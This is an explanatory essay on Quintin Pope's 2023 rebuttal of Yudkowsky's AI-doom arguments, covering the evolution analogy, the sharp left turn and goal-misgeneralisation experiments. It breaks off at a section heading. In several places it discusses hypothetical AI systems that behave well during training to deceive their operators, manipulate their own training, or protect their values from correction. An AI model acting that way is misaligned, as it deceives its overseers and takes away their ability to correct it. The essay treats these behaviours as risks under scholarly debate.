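# Quintin Pope's "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" (2023)

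## The podcast, the post and the two positions

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) is an essay by the researcher Quintin Pope on whether advanced artificial intelligence is likely to wipe out humanity. Pope posted it on 21 March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It responds to the case for near-certain doom that Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a month earlier in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. The dispute is about *alignment*, or getting an AI system to have the aims and behaviour its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do this for a very powerful system, and that somebody will build one anyway. Pope thinks the methods already in use can probably do this, and that Yudkowsky's reasons for despair are mostly bad.

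Yudkowsky began his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as broadly competent as a human mind. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he came to believe that such a machine could be very hard to control and possibly deadly, so he began studying the danger and warning people about it. He started LessWrong, and in 2023 he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The Bankless episode came out on 20 February 2023 and ran for an hour and 38 minutes. Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, first asked about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky told them it was not smart enough to be a threat, but he feared its successors. He described a system that emails instructions to a laboratory, obtains custom proteins and uses them to build a microscopic weapon that kills everyone at once. The hosts had planned to end with cryptocurrency but dropped the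 topic because it felt pointless by then. Bankless later hosted the economist Robin Hanson to argue the other side.

Hanson also gave Pope a reason to write. He had observed that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own vocabulary, and that outsiders don't bother to learn it, so their objections stay general. Pope wanted to offer specific objections, as an "alignment insider" who put the chance of doom at around 5%. He goes through the episode in order, quoting passages and saying what he thinks is wrong with each. This makes the post easy to check against the interview but hard to summarise. He added several passages in response to readers' comments, the longest of them on why human evolution differs from the training of an AI.

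The post had drawn 230 comments by January 2025. One reviewer called it "perhaps the largest, most detailed piece of AI risk skepticism of 2023" and reported a much lower estimate of doom after reading it. Forum members nominated 662 posts for their vote on the year's writing, and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists this one 87th, outside the fifty that the site displays.

### How a network gets its behaviour

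Both men assume some knowledge of how current AI systems are made. Most are neural networks. A network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. The *weights* are the numbers inside the network that store what it has learned, and a large model has billions of them. Training code sets them automatically. It measures how wrong the network's output is (the *loss*), works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. In symbols, each step replaces a weight $w$ with $w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that controls the size of the step. This method is called *gradient descent*, and a training run repeats the step many times.

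A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. Developers then add some *reinforcement learning*. The model acts and receives a *reward* (a score for the action), and the update to its weights makes similar actions more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the rewards come from people's judgements of the model's answers. Developers trained ChatGPT this way, with much more pretraining than reinforcement learning.

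*Generalisation* is how a system behaves in situations that its training did not contain, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it later encounters. Pope frames the safety problem as whether an AI trained to act nicely where developers can oversee it will still act nicely where they can't. A system that behaves well under oversight may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may have a different aim that has so far called for the same behaviour. It would receive the same rewards in either case, so developers can't tell which aim it has from the rewards alone. *Inner alignment* is how well the aims a system acquires in training match the objective it was trained on.

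### Yudkowsky's case

In the podcast, Yudkowsky gave a shortened version of the argument in his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI, built on anything like the present path, will kill everyone. Pope had both the podcast and the list when he wrote in 2023, but not the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reports the book's thesis as the claim that life on Earth ends if the AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than humans at everything. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject that thesis. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, and they call the book the closest thing to one.

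Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success in the list. He would accept an AGI that carries out some world-changing piece of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or an AI with perfect values. He also doesn't call the problem unsolvable. He writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he objects that nobody has the textbook and the field is not on course to write it in time.

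Yudkowsky first argues that AI in general is not limited to human skill. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to study. He reasons that a machine better than people at everything is also better at building AI, so its advantage can compound. On the podcast he compared a superintelligence with the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's next move but can predict that it will win. He doubts that stopping at weaker, harmless systems would help for long, because chips are everywhere and know-how spreads. He estimates that five other groups could build the dangerous version two years after the leader could.

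Such a machine's aims would depend on its training, but Yudkowsky argues that training shapes only outward behaviour. He says developers have no general method for giving a network a chosen aim or for checking that it has that aim. His main example is natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but did not make them care about doing so. Developers also cannot let a system attempt mass murder, mark the attempt as an error and train again. They have to train it under safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, across a large distribution shift. A capable system with other aims might also behave well during training to deceive the people who run it.

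Yudkowsky has another reason to think that skill will survive this shift and good aims will not. A false belief causes wrong predictions, which show up in the loss, and gradient descent corrects it. But if a system has the wrong aim and still behaves correctly on every training example, there is no error to correct. In his words, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

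If training fixes a system's aims so loosely, they could be almost anything, and Yudkowsky holds that few of all possible minds would share human values. In his view, an AI that did not hate people would still have reason to kill them if it had another use for their atoms.

All this might still be survivable if people could learn from failure. In the 1950s the founders of AI hoped that a few researchers could make significant progress on language and self-improving machines in a single summer, but it took about seventy years. Researchers usually get over that sort of optimism because they learn from failed attempts and do better on the next one. A sufficiently powerful system with the wrong aims leaves nobody to try again. *AGI Ruin* calls this the problem of the "first critical try", and Yudkowsky writes that practically all of the real lethality comes from it.

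Yudkowsky's argument depends most on his claims about training, and Pope directs most of his objections at them. If training reliably gave a system the aims its makers intended, superhuman ability would be welcome, and the lack of a second try would matter much less.

### Pope's case

Pope begins with the kind of AI people will build. Yudkowsky had told Bankless that language models suited jobs where being right 80% of the time is good enough. He hoped progress would stall there, but expected that some of the investment pouring into the field would lead to something that works. Pope expects general AI to come from the recipe already in use. As evidence, he lists eleven attempts to beat it, several of which sound alarming, such as networks with access to their own weights, learned optimisers that optimise themselves, and language models that rewrite their own training data. He says that these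 mostly do not work very well, and that the current recipe became standard because it gave better results than anything else people had tried.

Pope's most important claim for safety is that the advances that do succeed usually work with existing alignment methods. He expects RLHF to work on a network whose architecture came from simulated evolution. He also expects that a learned optimiser could train a network by RLHF, perhaps after some retuning, because the error signals would differ from those it had learned on. One of the eleven items on his list, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, is an alignment method that combines reinforcement learning with the model's own rewriting of its training data. Pope considers the remaining problems "ordinary engineering challenges".

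Constitutional AI is a real case, while the evolved architecture and the learned optimiser are things that Pope expects to work. The whole record comes from systems too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky predicts that many problems will first appear in strong ones. A smooth history up to 2023 therefore fits both accounts. It is, however, evidence against a cruder fear that every advance in capability wrecks the safety methods that came before it.

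Pope also expected AI abilities to keep rising quickly but smoothly, as they had in the nearly three years since the language model GPT-3. He thought the example of Go was misleading because Go is narrow. A program could probably learn to sort lists better than any human in about a second, he wrote, and nobody would conclude much from that about general intelligence. Go also has exact rules for who has won, so a computer can play and score as many games as needed. Scientific research has no such automatic score, so Pope thought human-written examples would be much harder to replace there. He added that an AI could transform the world, or endanger it, while remaining worse than people at some tasks. This makes a sudden leap to superiority in everything less likely, but it also means that AI could become dangerous before reaching such superiority.

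Pope's objections draw on a view of where values come from that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts. On this view, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions ("shards"), each active in certain contexts and built up over a lifetime of rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Alex Turner then worked, gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or telling a joke, and the person becomes more inclined to do that kind of thing.

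Pope thinks the brain learns in the same way as a language model, mostly by prediction, in its case of what the senses will deliver next, with a smaller amount of reward to direct it. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he concluded that developers should have AI systems form values, as far as possible, by the process that forms them in people. He compared two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces every visible detail, while a painter who makes the picture again will get many details wrong but may reproduce the texture of the brushwork even if nobody thought to ask for it. Since nobody can write out human values in full, Pope prefers the painter's method. His argument assumes that deep learning is like repainting the picture, which depends on how closely neural networks resemble brains.

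Pope's objections don't prove that AI is safe, and he doesn't claim they do. He says he is explaining why he doesn't accept the arguments that alignment is impossible in the current paradigm, and is mostly not offering a new one to fix the problems Yudkowsky describes. A reader could agree with every objection and still fear AI for reasons that never came up on the podcast. Pope himself puts the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. If his objections are right, they remove reasons to think doom is nearly certain, but they don't by themselves establish that figure or any other.

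Pope says that he and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating hostile intelligences, but that Yudkowsky "just thinks it's much harder than I do". They disagree on three points. First, Yudkowsky treats human evolution as the one known case of an optimising process that produced general intelligence, and takes it as a warning about training, while Pope thinks it provides roughly no evidence about how hard alignment is. Second, they disagree about whether training can give an AI human values. Third, because no experiment available in 2023 could settle the matter, they disagree about whose predictions deserve trust and whether frameworks from other fields, especially computer security, are any guide to AI alignment.

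## Whether evolution tells us how trained AI will behave

Natural selection favours traits that help an organism pass on its genes, either through its own offspring or through relatives who carry the same genes. Biologists call success at this *inclusive genetic fitness*. Humans evolved this way, yet almost none of them try to maximise their fitness. They want food, sex, friendship and children, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky infers that an optimising process can select for one thing over a very long time and still produce minds that want other things. Gradient descent is also an optimising process, so he expects that an AI will not acquire the aim its developers train it for. He suggested on the podcast that the field might need a different methodology altogether.

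Yudkowsky also wrote in *AGI Ruin* that human behaviour still served fitness fairly well after the introduction of farming, but stopped serving it well when people acquired contraception and a lot of other technology in one fast burst. By analogy, an AI could behave as intended for most of its development and stop once it became much more capable.

### What evolution trains

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope calls the argument "completely wrong" and divides every existing learning process, human or artificial, into three levels.

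| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the learner has picked up | Connectome (the connections between brain cells) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies the stored information to the present situation | Activations | Activations |

Natural selection acts on the genome and has very little direct effect on the connectome, because children don't inherit their parents' skills or opinions. Gradient descent acts on the network's weights. Pope allows that the genome wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat, and that it influences people's values through the brain's reward circuits. But the genome doesn't set those values, whereas gradient descent can adjust whatever in the network serves as its values.

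Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour brains that came to value it. He compares getting humans to value fitness to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have some concept of human values during training.

On Pope's three-level account, a prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are two learners with much the same genome, and they behave differently because they learned from different surroundings. Yudkowsky's argument instead treats humanity as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Safety researchers want to know how a single trained system will behave in new situations. Pope says two separately trained systems will usually differ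 more than one system does when its inputs change, so he thinks the analogy with evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is.

### Ice cream under two readings

Yudkowsky's example on the podcast was ice cream. He said humans evolved to want things like honey and cooked gazelle, but ice cream suited their taste buds better than anything in the ancestral environment. If we treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, behaviour in training completely failed to predict behaviour in deployment.

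Pope explains the modern taste for ice cream as a series of causes. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more children, so evolution produced reward circuits that respond to those foods. When someone today eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. Companies profit from foods with this effect, so they make more of them. On this reading, there were two sets of training runs, one that rewarded eating gazelle and one that rewarded eating ice cream, so it is unsurprising that people in the modern set like ice cream. Without the reward, the preference would not form. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

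Pope says this isn't easy, since modern reinforcement learning often uses learned reward functions "whose exact contours are unknown to their creators". This is a significant concession, because the mechanism is familiar, as he says, but can still be hard to control. Taste buds are also a reward function, and they worked well until somebody invented a food that overstimulated them. A developer who wants to follow Pope's advice has to find out which bad actions the reward function would score highly, preferably before a capable AI does.

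Pope's correction is sound because evolution did not train human values directly, and a gap between two separately trained learners can't show how far one trained system will stray in new situations. But if the human case isn't an example of a trained system in a new situation, it also can't show that such systems behave well.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and later co-author, also drew on human history to predict a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly jump across many fields and the alignment methods that had worked until then stop working. Human brains changed little while humans went from stone tools to spacecraft. The human mind, which evolution had built, began to gain abilities far faster than evolution could supply them. Soares argues that gradient descent could likewise produce something inside a network that improves much faster than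 gradient descent could improve it.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published three weeks after his response to the podcast, offered a different explanation of the human jump. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second. Over a generation of twenty years that comes to roughly 1.2 billion updates, while evolution gets to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, then

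$$\frac{1.2\times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} \approx 10^{5},$$

so culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The calculation counts one brain update as worth one generation of selection, and nobody has measured that exchange rate. Pope thinks it is conservative. His argument needs only a very large gap, which had no effect for as long as death erased the learning and a dramatic effect once culture began to save it.

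According to Pope, AI developers don't waste learning on a comparable scale. They don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the training code. They put most of their computing power into training one large model. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. To repeat the jump in human capabilities the same way, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective made no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to a car company run by "insane space clowns" that fits landmines as hubcaps. The explosions that follow are not evidence that other manufacturers' cars will explode.

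Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or collect new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists could. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to allow experiments along the way. He worries more about self-directed data collection, because the resulting feedback loops could move an AI away from human-compatible values.

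The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Pope had overstated his case. He argued that anyone who learned that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, would surely become less worried about AI, so the history we actually have must be some reason for worry. He also thought that AI systems doing AI research would be very much like humans working out how to teach other humans, the process Pope credits with the original jump in human capabilities.

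Pope answered with probabilities. Let $H$ be the human jump and $G$ the hypothesis that optimising processes in general tend to produce such jumps. Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(G\mid H)}{P(\text{not }G\mid H)}=\frac{P(H\mid G)}{P(H\mid \text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}.$$

Soares's argument works only if the human jump was unlikely without $G$. Pope thought that culture, together with the waste that preceded it, made the jump nearly certain either way. If so, both probabilities in the middle fraction are close to 1, and the odds on $G$ don't change. He considered a world of slow civilisation and fitness-maximising people close to impossible, and said it would break almost all his models of how optimisers gain abilities. Mowshowitz didn't accept that the jump was that inevitable, but he agreed that if it was, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms instead.

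The algebra is right, so the dispute is about whether Pope has the history right. The researcher Jan Kulveit doubted that anyone understands that history well enough to say. Many animals already pass information to their young by imitation, by chemical signals or by changing the environment, as beavers do with dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same, which suggests that a lot of brain tissue was devoted to imitation long before humans existed. If passing more information between generations would have brought such enormous gains, it is odd that the ability to do so did not evolve earlier.

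Kulveit suggested that the important event may have been the start of culture as a second evolutionary process, in which practices compete and spread from brain to brain. He imagined a world where an ancestor can cast a useful spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. The ancestors have ample capacity to pass the string on and only need to find it by chance. When they do, their abilities jump. Pope's account of AI training does not rule out a similar discovery.

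One reader replied that beaver dams and imitation are far weaker than speech, because they don't let each generation improve on what the last one worked out. That seems a fair defence of Pope's account of accumulation. But Pope's conclusion that there is no reason to cite evolution in forecasting AI progress holds only if we know the mechanism, and Kulveit gives good reasons to think we know it only in part. Human history is then weak evidence for sudden jumps, which is more than Pope allows but much less than Soares needs for his forecast. Kulveit was sceptical of strong conclusions from evolution in either direction.

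### Was fitness ever the target?

Pope accepts that humans are badly misaligned with genetic fitness but denies that this matters for AI. The writer Kaj Sotala disputed that humans are misaligned with it. He argued that evolution selects for particular traits, and that the traits it favours keep changing. For example, soot from English factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common. When the air cleared, the pale ones returned. "Fitness" measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given moment, and Sotala thinks it is misleading to call it evolution's goal.

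Sotala also denies that contraception broke a link between people's desires and reproduction that had held until modern times. Foraging peoples have long limited the size of their families, often by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Evolution gave people a desire for children along with many other desires, and how people weigh them depends on their circumstances. Most people still want children, so Sotala sees the human record as weak evidence that trained aims survive a large gain in ability.

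A commenter agreed with most of the biology but rejected the conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning can also have a moving target. When a Go program plays against itself, a tactic that won games last week may now lose them. More importantly, the commenter said, the pessimists never claimed that new desires appear from nowhere. They fear that an AI has had the wrong drive all along and pleases people because they can switch it off. The same drive would produce very different behaviour once they no longer could.

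Sotala then accepted that a drive may have unintended results when circumstances change, but not that the results will by default be unrecognisably far from what the trainer wanted. The commenter thought the first claim was enough to cause trouble, because abstract drives such as curiosity or the fear of death don't specify any particular action. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox, acting on motives as old as the species. That outcome was good, but it shows that unchanged motives can lead to unfamiliar behaviour. How far an AI's behaviour would change depends on which drives it has, and we can't determine that from the history of human families.

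### The analogy in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares still make the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" returns to the ice cream example. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book points out that people prefer ice cream to bear fat with honey and salt, even though the bear fat mixture has more calories, and that some deliberately eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. The sucralose example is better than the one from the podcast because people seek out the sweetness that once indicated food and do without the food. This more closely matches the fear that an AI will pursue something that merely accompanied what its developers wanted.

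The book's online supplement also partly answers the complaint about mechanism. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares the developers to natural selection because they don't design an AI's mind from first principles. It says that "any method for growing a superintelligence is likely to run into messes", including methods with no biological parallel. If so, the case no longer depends on how closely gradient descent resembles evolution, but it then needs other support.

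Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter offers almost none. They object to the analogy for much the same reason as Pope, and they too think learning within a human life is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too, so in their view "you do get what you train for". But the person in this example stays in the kind of society that taught the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what happens after the learner acquires new powers, so a better test would be whether the same person still condemns lending at interest after twenty years in banking.

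Other critics have proposed replacements for the evolution analogy. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder choosing animals with the traits he wants. *the evolution argument sucks* argues that a better comparison is how a person's reward circuits shape their values over a lifetime, but that experiments on actual language models are better still, and it recommends giving up analogies altogether.

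### Experiments on trained agents

Researchers had already used video games to produce a small version of the failure Yudkowsky describes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

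The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out whether it was heading for the wall there, they made the wall permeable. The agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to go right. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, which is when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

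Pope's advice about ice cream would not have prevented this. Nobody rewarded the agent for a bad action, and the reward function was what the designers intended. Going right and getting the coin coincided throughout training, so the agent earned the same reward whichever it was pursuing. The agent was also a single system that people trained and then tested elsewhere, which is the situation Pope says evolution fails to represent.

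When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere. But a designer has to suspect that an agent has confused two goals before correcting it, and must be able to create situations in which those goals lead to different behavior. That is easy with coins but much harder when the situation is one where an AI could seize power.

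In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare such results to humans who care about food or love more than about their number of descendants, but what the experiments show doesn't depend on that comparison.

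In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether one can predict which unintended goal an agent will pick up. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 had a further stage of training with a new goal. The researchers then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had never had to choose during training, so they might have wandered at random.

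The agents had acquired fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them. The researchers gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object $A$ over object $B$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas one of the maze agents in the 2021 experiments had followed colour over shape 89% of the time. A rule of thumb from one set-up may therefore fail in another.

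Preferences from the early stage of training also survived the later one, even for features that the new goal lacked. This suggests that developers may struggle to train away an unwanted aim later, but that a good aim instilled early may last. Brown and Young then built a simple model of how preferences form. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. In these mazes, at least, unintended preferences followed a pattern that people could work out in advance, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict".

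The study used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Its agents, like those in CoinRun, learned from pictures of a game and had no concept of what their designers wanted. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and Pope's optimism relies on that difference.

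## Whether training can give an AI human values

Pope expects training on human text to produce minds that resemble human ones, but Yudkowsky disagrees. On the podcast, Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. He described every person as "the same make and model of car" in a slightly different colour. On this view, if developers have little control over where in the sphere an AI ends up, it will almost certainly be outside the human corner.

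Pope calls this picture "extremely misleading". A LessWrong user, Vaniver, replied section by section in the comments, defending the picture and much else that Yudkowsky had said. Yudkowsky did not write a full answer, but another commenter reported that he called Vaniver's reply "pretty decent".

### The space of minds

Pope's objection uses the idea of *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. This can be far smaller than the number of dimensions in the surrounding space. For example, a mountain road winds through three dimensions, but you can locate any car on it by its distance from the start. Pope says real high-dimensional data almost always lies in a region with low intrinsic dimension, and he expects the same of the minds people could build soon.

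His example is an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights, which researchers trained by adjusting only 40 numbers. If $w_0$ is the list of starting weights, training of this kind searches only among networks of the form

$$w = w_0 + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_{40}d_{40},$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of weights and gradient descent changes only the numbers $z_1,\dots,z_{40}$. The reachable networks have at most 40 intrinsic dimensions. Ordinary training adjusts every weight and is much less restricted, but Pope still expects its results to occupy a tiny part of the space. He also cites work that joined pieces of separately trained networks, which suggests that similar training leads to similar internal representations.

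The minds developers can create depend on the learning process and the data. Pope thinks few learning processes work well. The data for powerful AI will come mostly from human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. He thinks data shapes a mind far more than the network's design does, so he expects the resulting AIs to be more like us than one would expect from Yudkowsky's sphere of possible minds.

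Vaniver accepted Pope's point about geometry but denied that it contradicted Yudkowsky, whose comparison of humans to cars of the same model already implies that human minds vary along few dimensions. Vaniver argued that if the minds we could build had 40 intrinsic dimensions and humans differed from one another on only three, an AI could differ from every human on the other 37. Pope answered that his main point was about data. He said that training on human-like data had already gone a surprisingly long way towards human-like behaviour, so developers could get close to human minds on the dimensions that matter for values without copying the brain.

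I think a narrow road can still miss your house, and so Vaniver is right that thinness alone settles nothing.

If training gives an AI human values, those values have to come from the training data. The image classifier is no evidence that this can happen, because it learned only to label pictures. Human text clearly gives a model human concepts and a human way of talking, but Pope still has to show, through the rest of his arguments, that it also gives the model human aims.

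### Copying a strawberry

Yudkowsky told Bankless he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with "our basic notions of morality". His example of a difficult task was getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world as a side effect.

Pope replies that nobody could raise a child whose values revolved around duplicating one strawberry. A method that could produce such a mind would be fundamentally different from the only process known to produce human values, and he sees no reason to look for such a method. He also says that a behaviour is generally easier to instil in a model when more data demonstrates it. Almost no examples show people duplicating strawberries, while a great many show people acting on ordinary human values. Pope doesn't want a technique that works equally well for every goal, because it would make it easy to build an agent obsessed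 with paperclips. To duplicate a strawberry, he would train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions and not disrupting things, and then have it work through the biology in many steps under human supervision.

Vaniver thought this missed the purpose of the example, which is to name a clear task that requires new science and ask whether an AI can do it safely. A customer-service bot never has to do such a task, but an AI that runs enormous research projects does, and so does one that helps stop other people from deploying rogue AIs. Few humans have ever shown they can help do that either.

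Vaniver asked whether the training that keeps a chatbot from offending users would also keep a biology model from accidentally killing patients. Pope said that it would if developers also applied RLHF to the model's biological outputs. If they applied it only to language, the result would depend on whether the model's words correctly described the biological sequences it produced. If the descriptions were correct, limits on the words would also limit the sequences. If they were wrong, the model couldn't use language to plan its biology and would be less capable. This is a good answer for a model whose plans people can read and judge, but RLHF on the sequences themselves requires someone who can tell a medicine from a poison by inspecting the sequence or testing it safely.

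### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding more powerful machines when people are happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces", which would earn the AI a high reward but be worthless.

Pope doubts Hibbard's plan would work, but he thinks Yudkowsky's objection fails to refute it. Yudkowsky assumes the AI will come to want whatever its reward function measures. In Pope's view, reward strengthens the kinds of thinking that led to it. The outcome depends on which rewards the agent actually received, what it was thinking before each one, and what other patterns of thought accompanied those thoughts. An agent that earned its rewards by cheering people up may end up disposed to cheer people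 up, with no interest in molecular smiles.

Pope makes the same argument about prediction. Yudkowsky offered what he called a "very unreliable wild guess" that a model trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny human-like things that are easier to predict. Pope answers that language models predict text without having prediction as a goal. A model told that it can influence its future training data chooses as the character in the prompt might, rather than simply picking the most predictable texts. People's brains also learn to predict what they will see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make their surroundings more predictable. Pope later admitted that the comparison with people "overclaims a bit", because some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable its surroundings are, but he kept the conclusion.

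The CoinRun agent supports Pope here, since it was rewarded for getting coins but learned to go right. But *AGI Ruin* also observes that training on an objective doesn't produce a mind that pursues that objective, and treats this as a reason for alarm. If reward doesn't become the goal, developers can drop one frightening prediction, but they also lose the easiest way to predict what the goal will be. Pope's list of factors is a start toward another way, though in 2023 nobody could use it to calculate what goals a large model would have.

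### Security mindset

People who work in computer security look at a system and ask how someone could abuse it. *Security Mindset*, a LessWrong post on this habit, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on a product that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier said a better idea would be to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to think this way. In 2017 he wrote two posts on the subject, including the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He argued that a secure system needs a strong positive argument that it will hold, because a designer can go on finding and patching flaws forever.

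Pope thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from security to apply. For instance, swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. More importantly, he argues, training has no adversary. A security defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But gradient descent won't adapt to defeat a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time. Pope calls such a method "very close to a full alignment solution".

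How close depends on how many times people use it. If each training run has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 50 runs is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.395,$$

or about 40%. No adversary is needed for that, only repetition. If one misaligned system can kill everyone, as Yudkowsky fears, 99% is nowhere near enough.

Pope expects developers to improve on a 99% chance of success per training run by comparing several runs. They could have the models check one another, search for inputs on which the models behave differently, or transplant part of one model's activations into another and see whether the recipient becomes less aligned. If failures are independent, three runs would all go wrong about once in a million attempts ($0.01^3$). But if the fault lies in something the runs share, such as the reward function, all three models can go wrong in the same way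 and still agree, and the chance of failure stays at 1%. Pope also argues, in his account of mind space, that similar training produces similar networks, which makes this problem worse.

Vaniver objected that Pope had ignored the AI's own intelligence: "The call is coming from inside the house!" Pope replied that the laws governing training are not adversaries, though a misaligned AI would be. Vaniver agreed with both points. But developers have to choose the loss function and training data before they know what kind of mind will result, and Vaniver thought that most choices lead to a misaligned one. On that view, developers need a security mindset when they design the training, because it would be too late to adopt one afterwards.

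Some researchers also fear that a network could acquire its own aims during training and manipulate the process to protect them. Pope finds this about as plausible as a person's visual cortex deceiving the rest of the brain. Vaniver thought other parts of the brain do something similar, as when the stories people tell about themselves become self-perpetuating and harm them. Pope answered that loops like these need a learner that can influence its future training data, which a model in pretraining cannot do. This answer is more reassuring about pretraining than about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions.

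Pope also doesn't think an aligned AI has to withstand every possible attack. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any human act badly, and decent people try to avoid such situations. He wants AIs to likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt their values, and he saw weak signs of this in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Vaniver agreed that this would be easier to achieve than perfect resistance, but expected that an AI that protects its values would also protect them from its operators. That would be dangerous if the values needed correcting, though welcome if they were already right.

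### Knowing and caring

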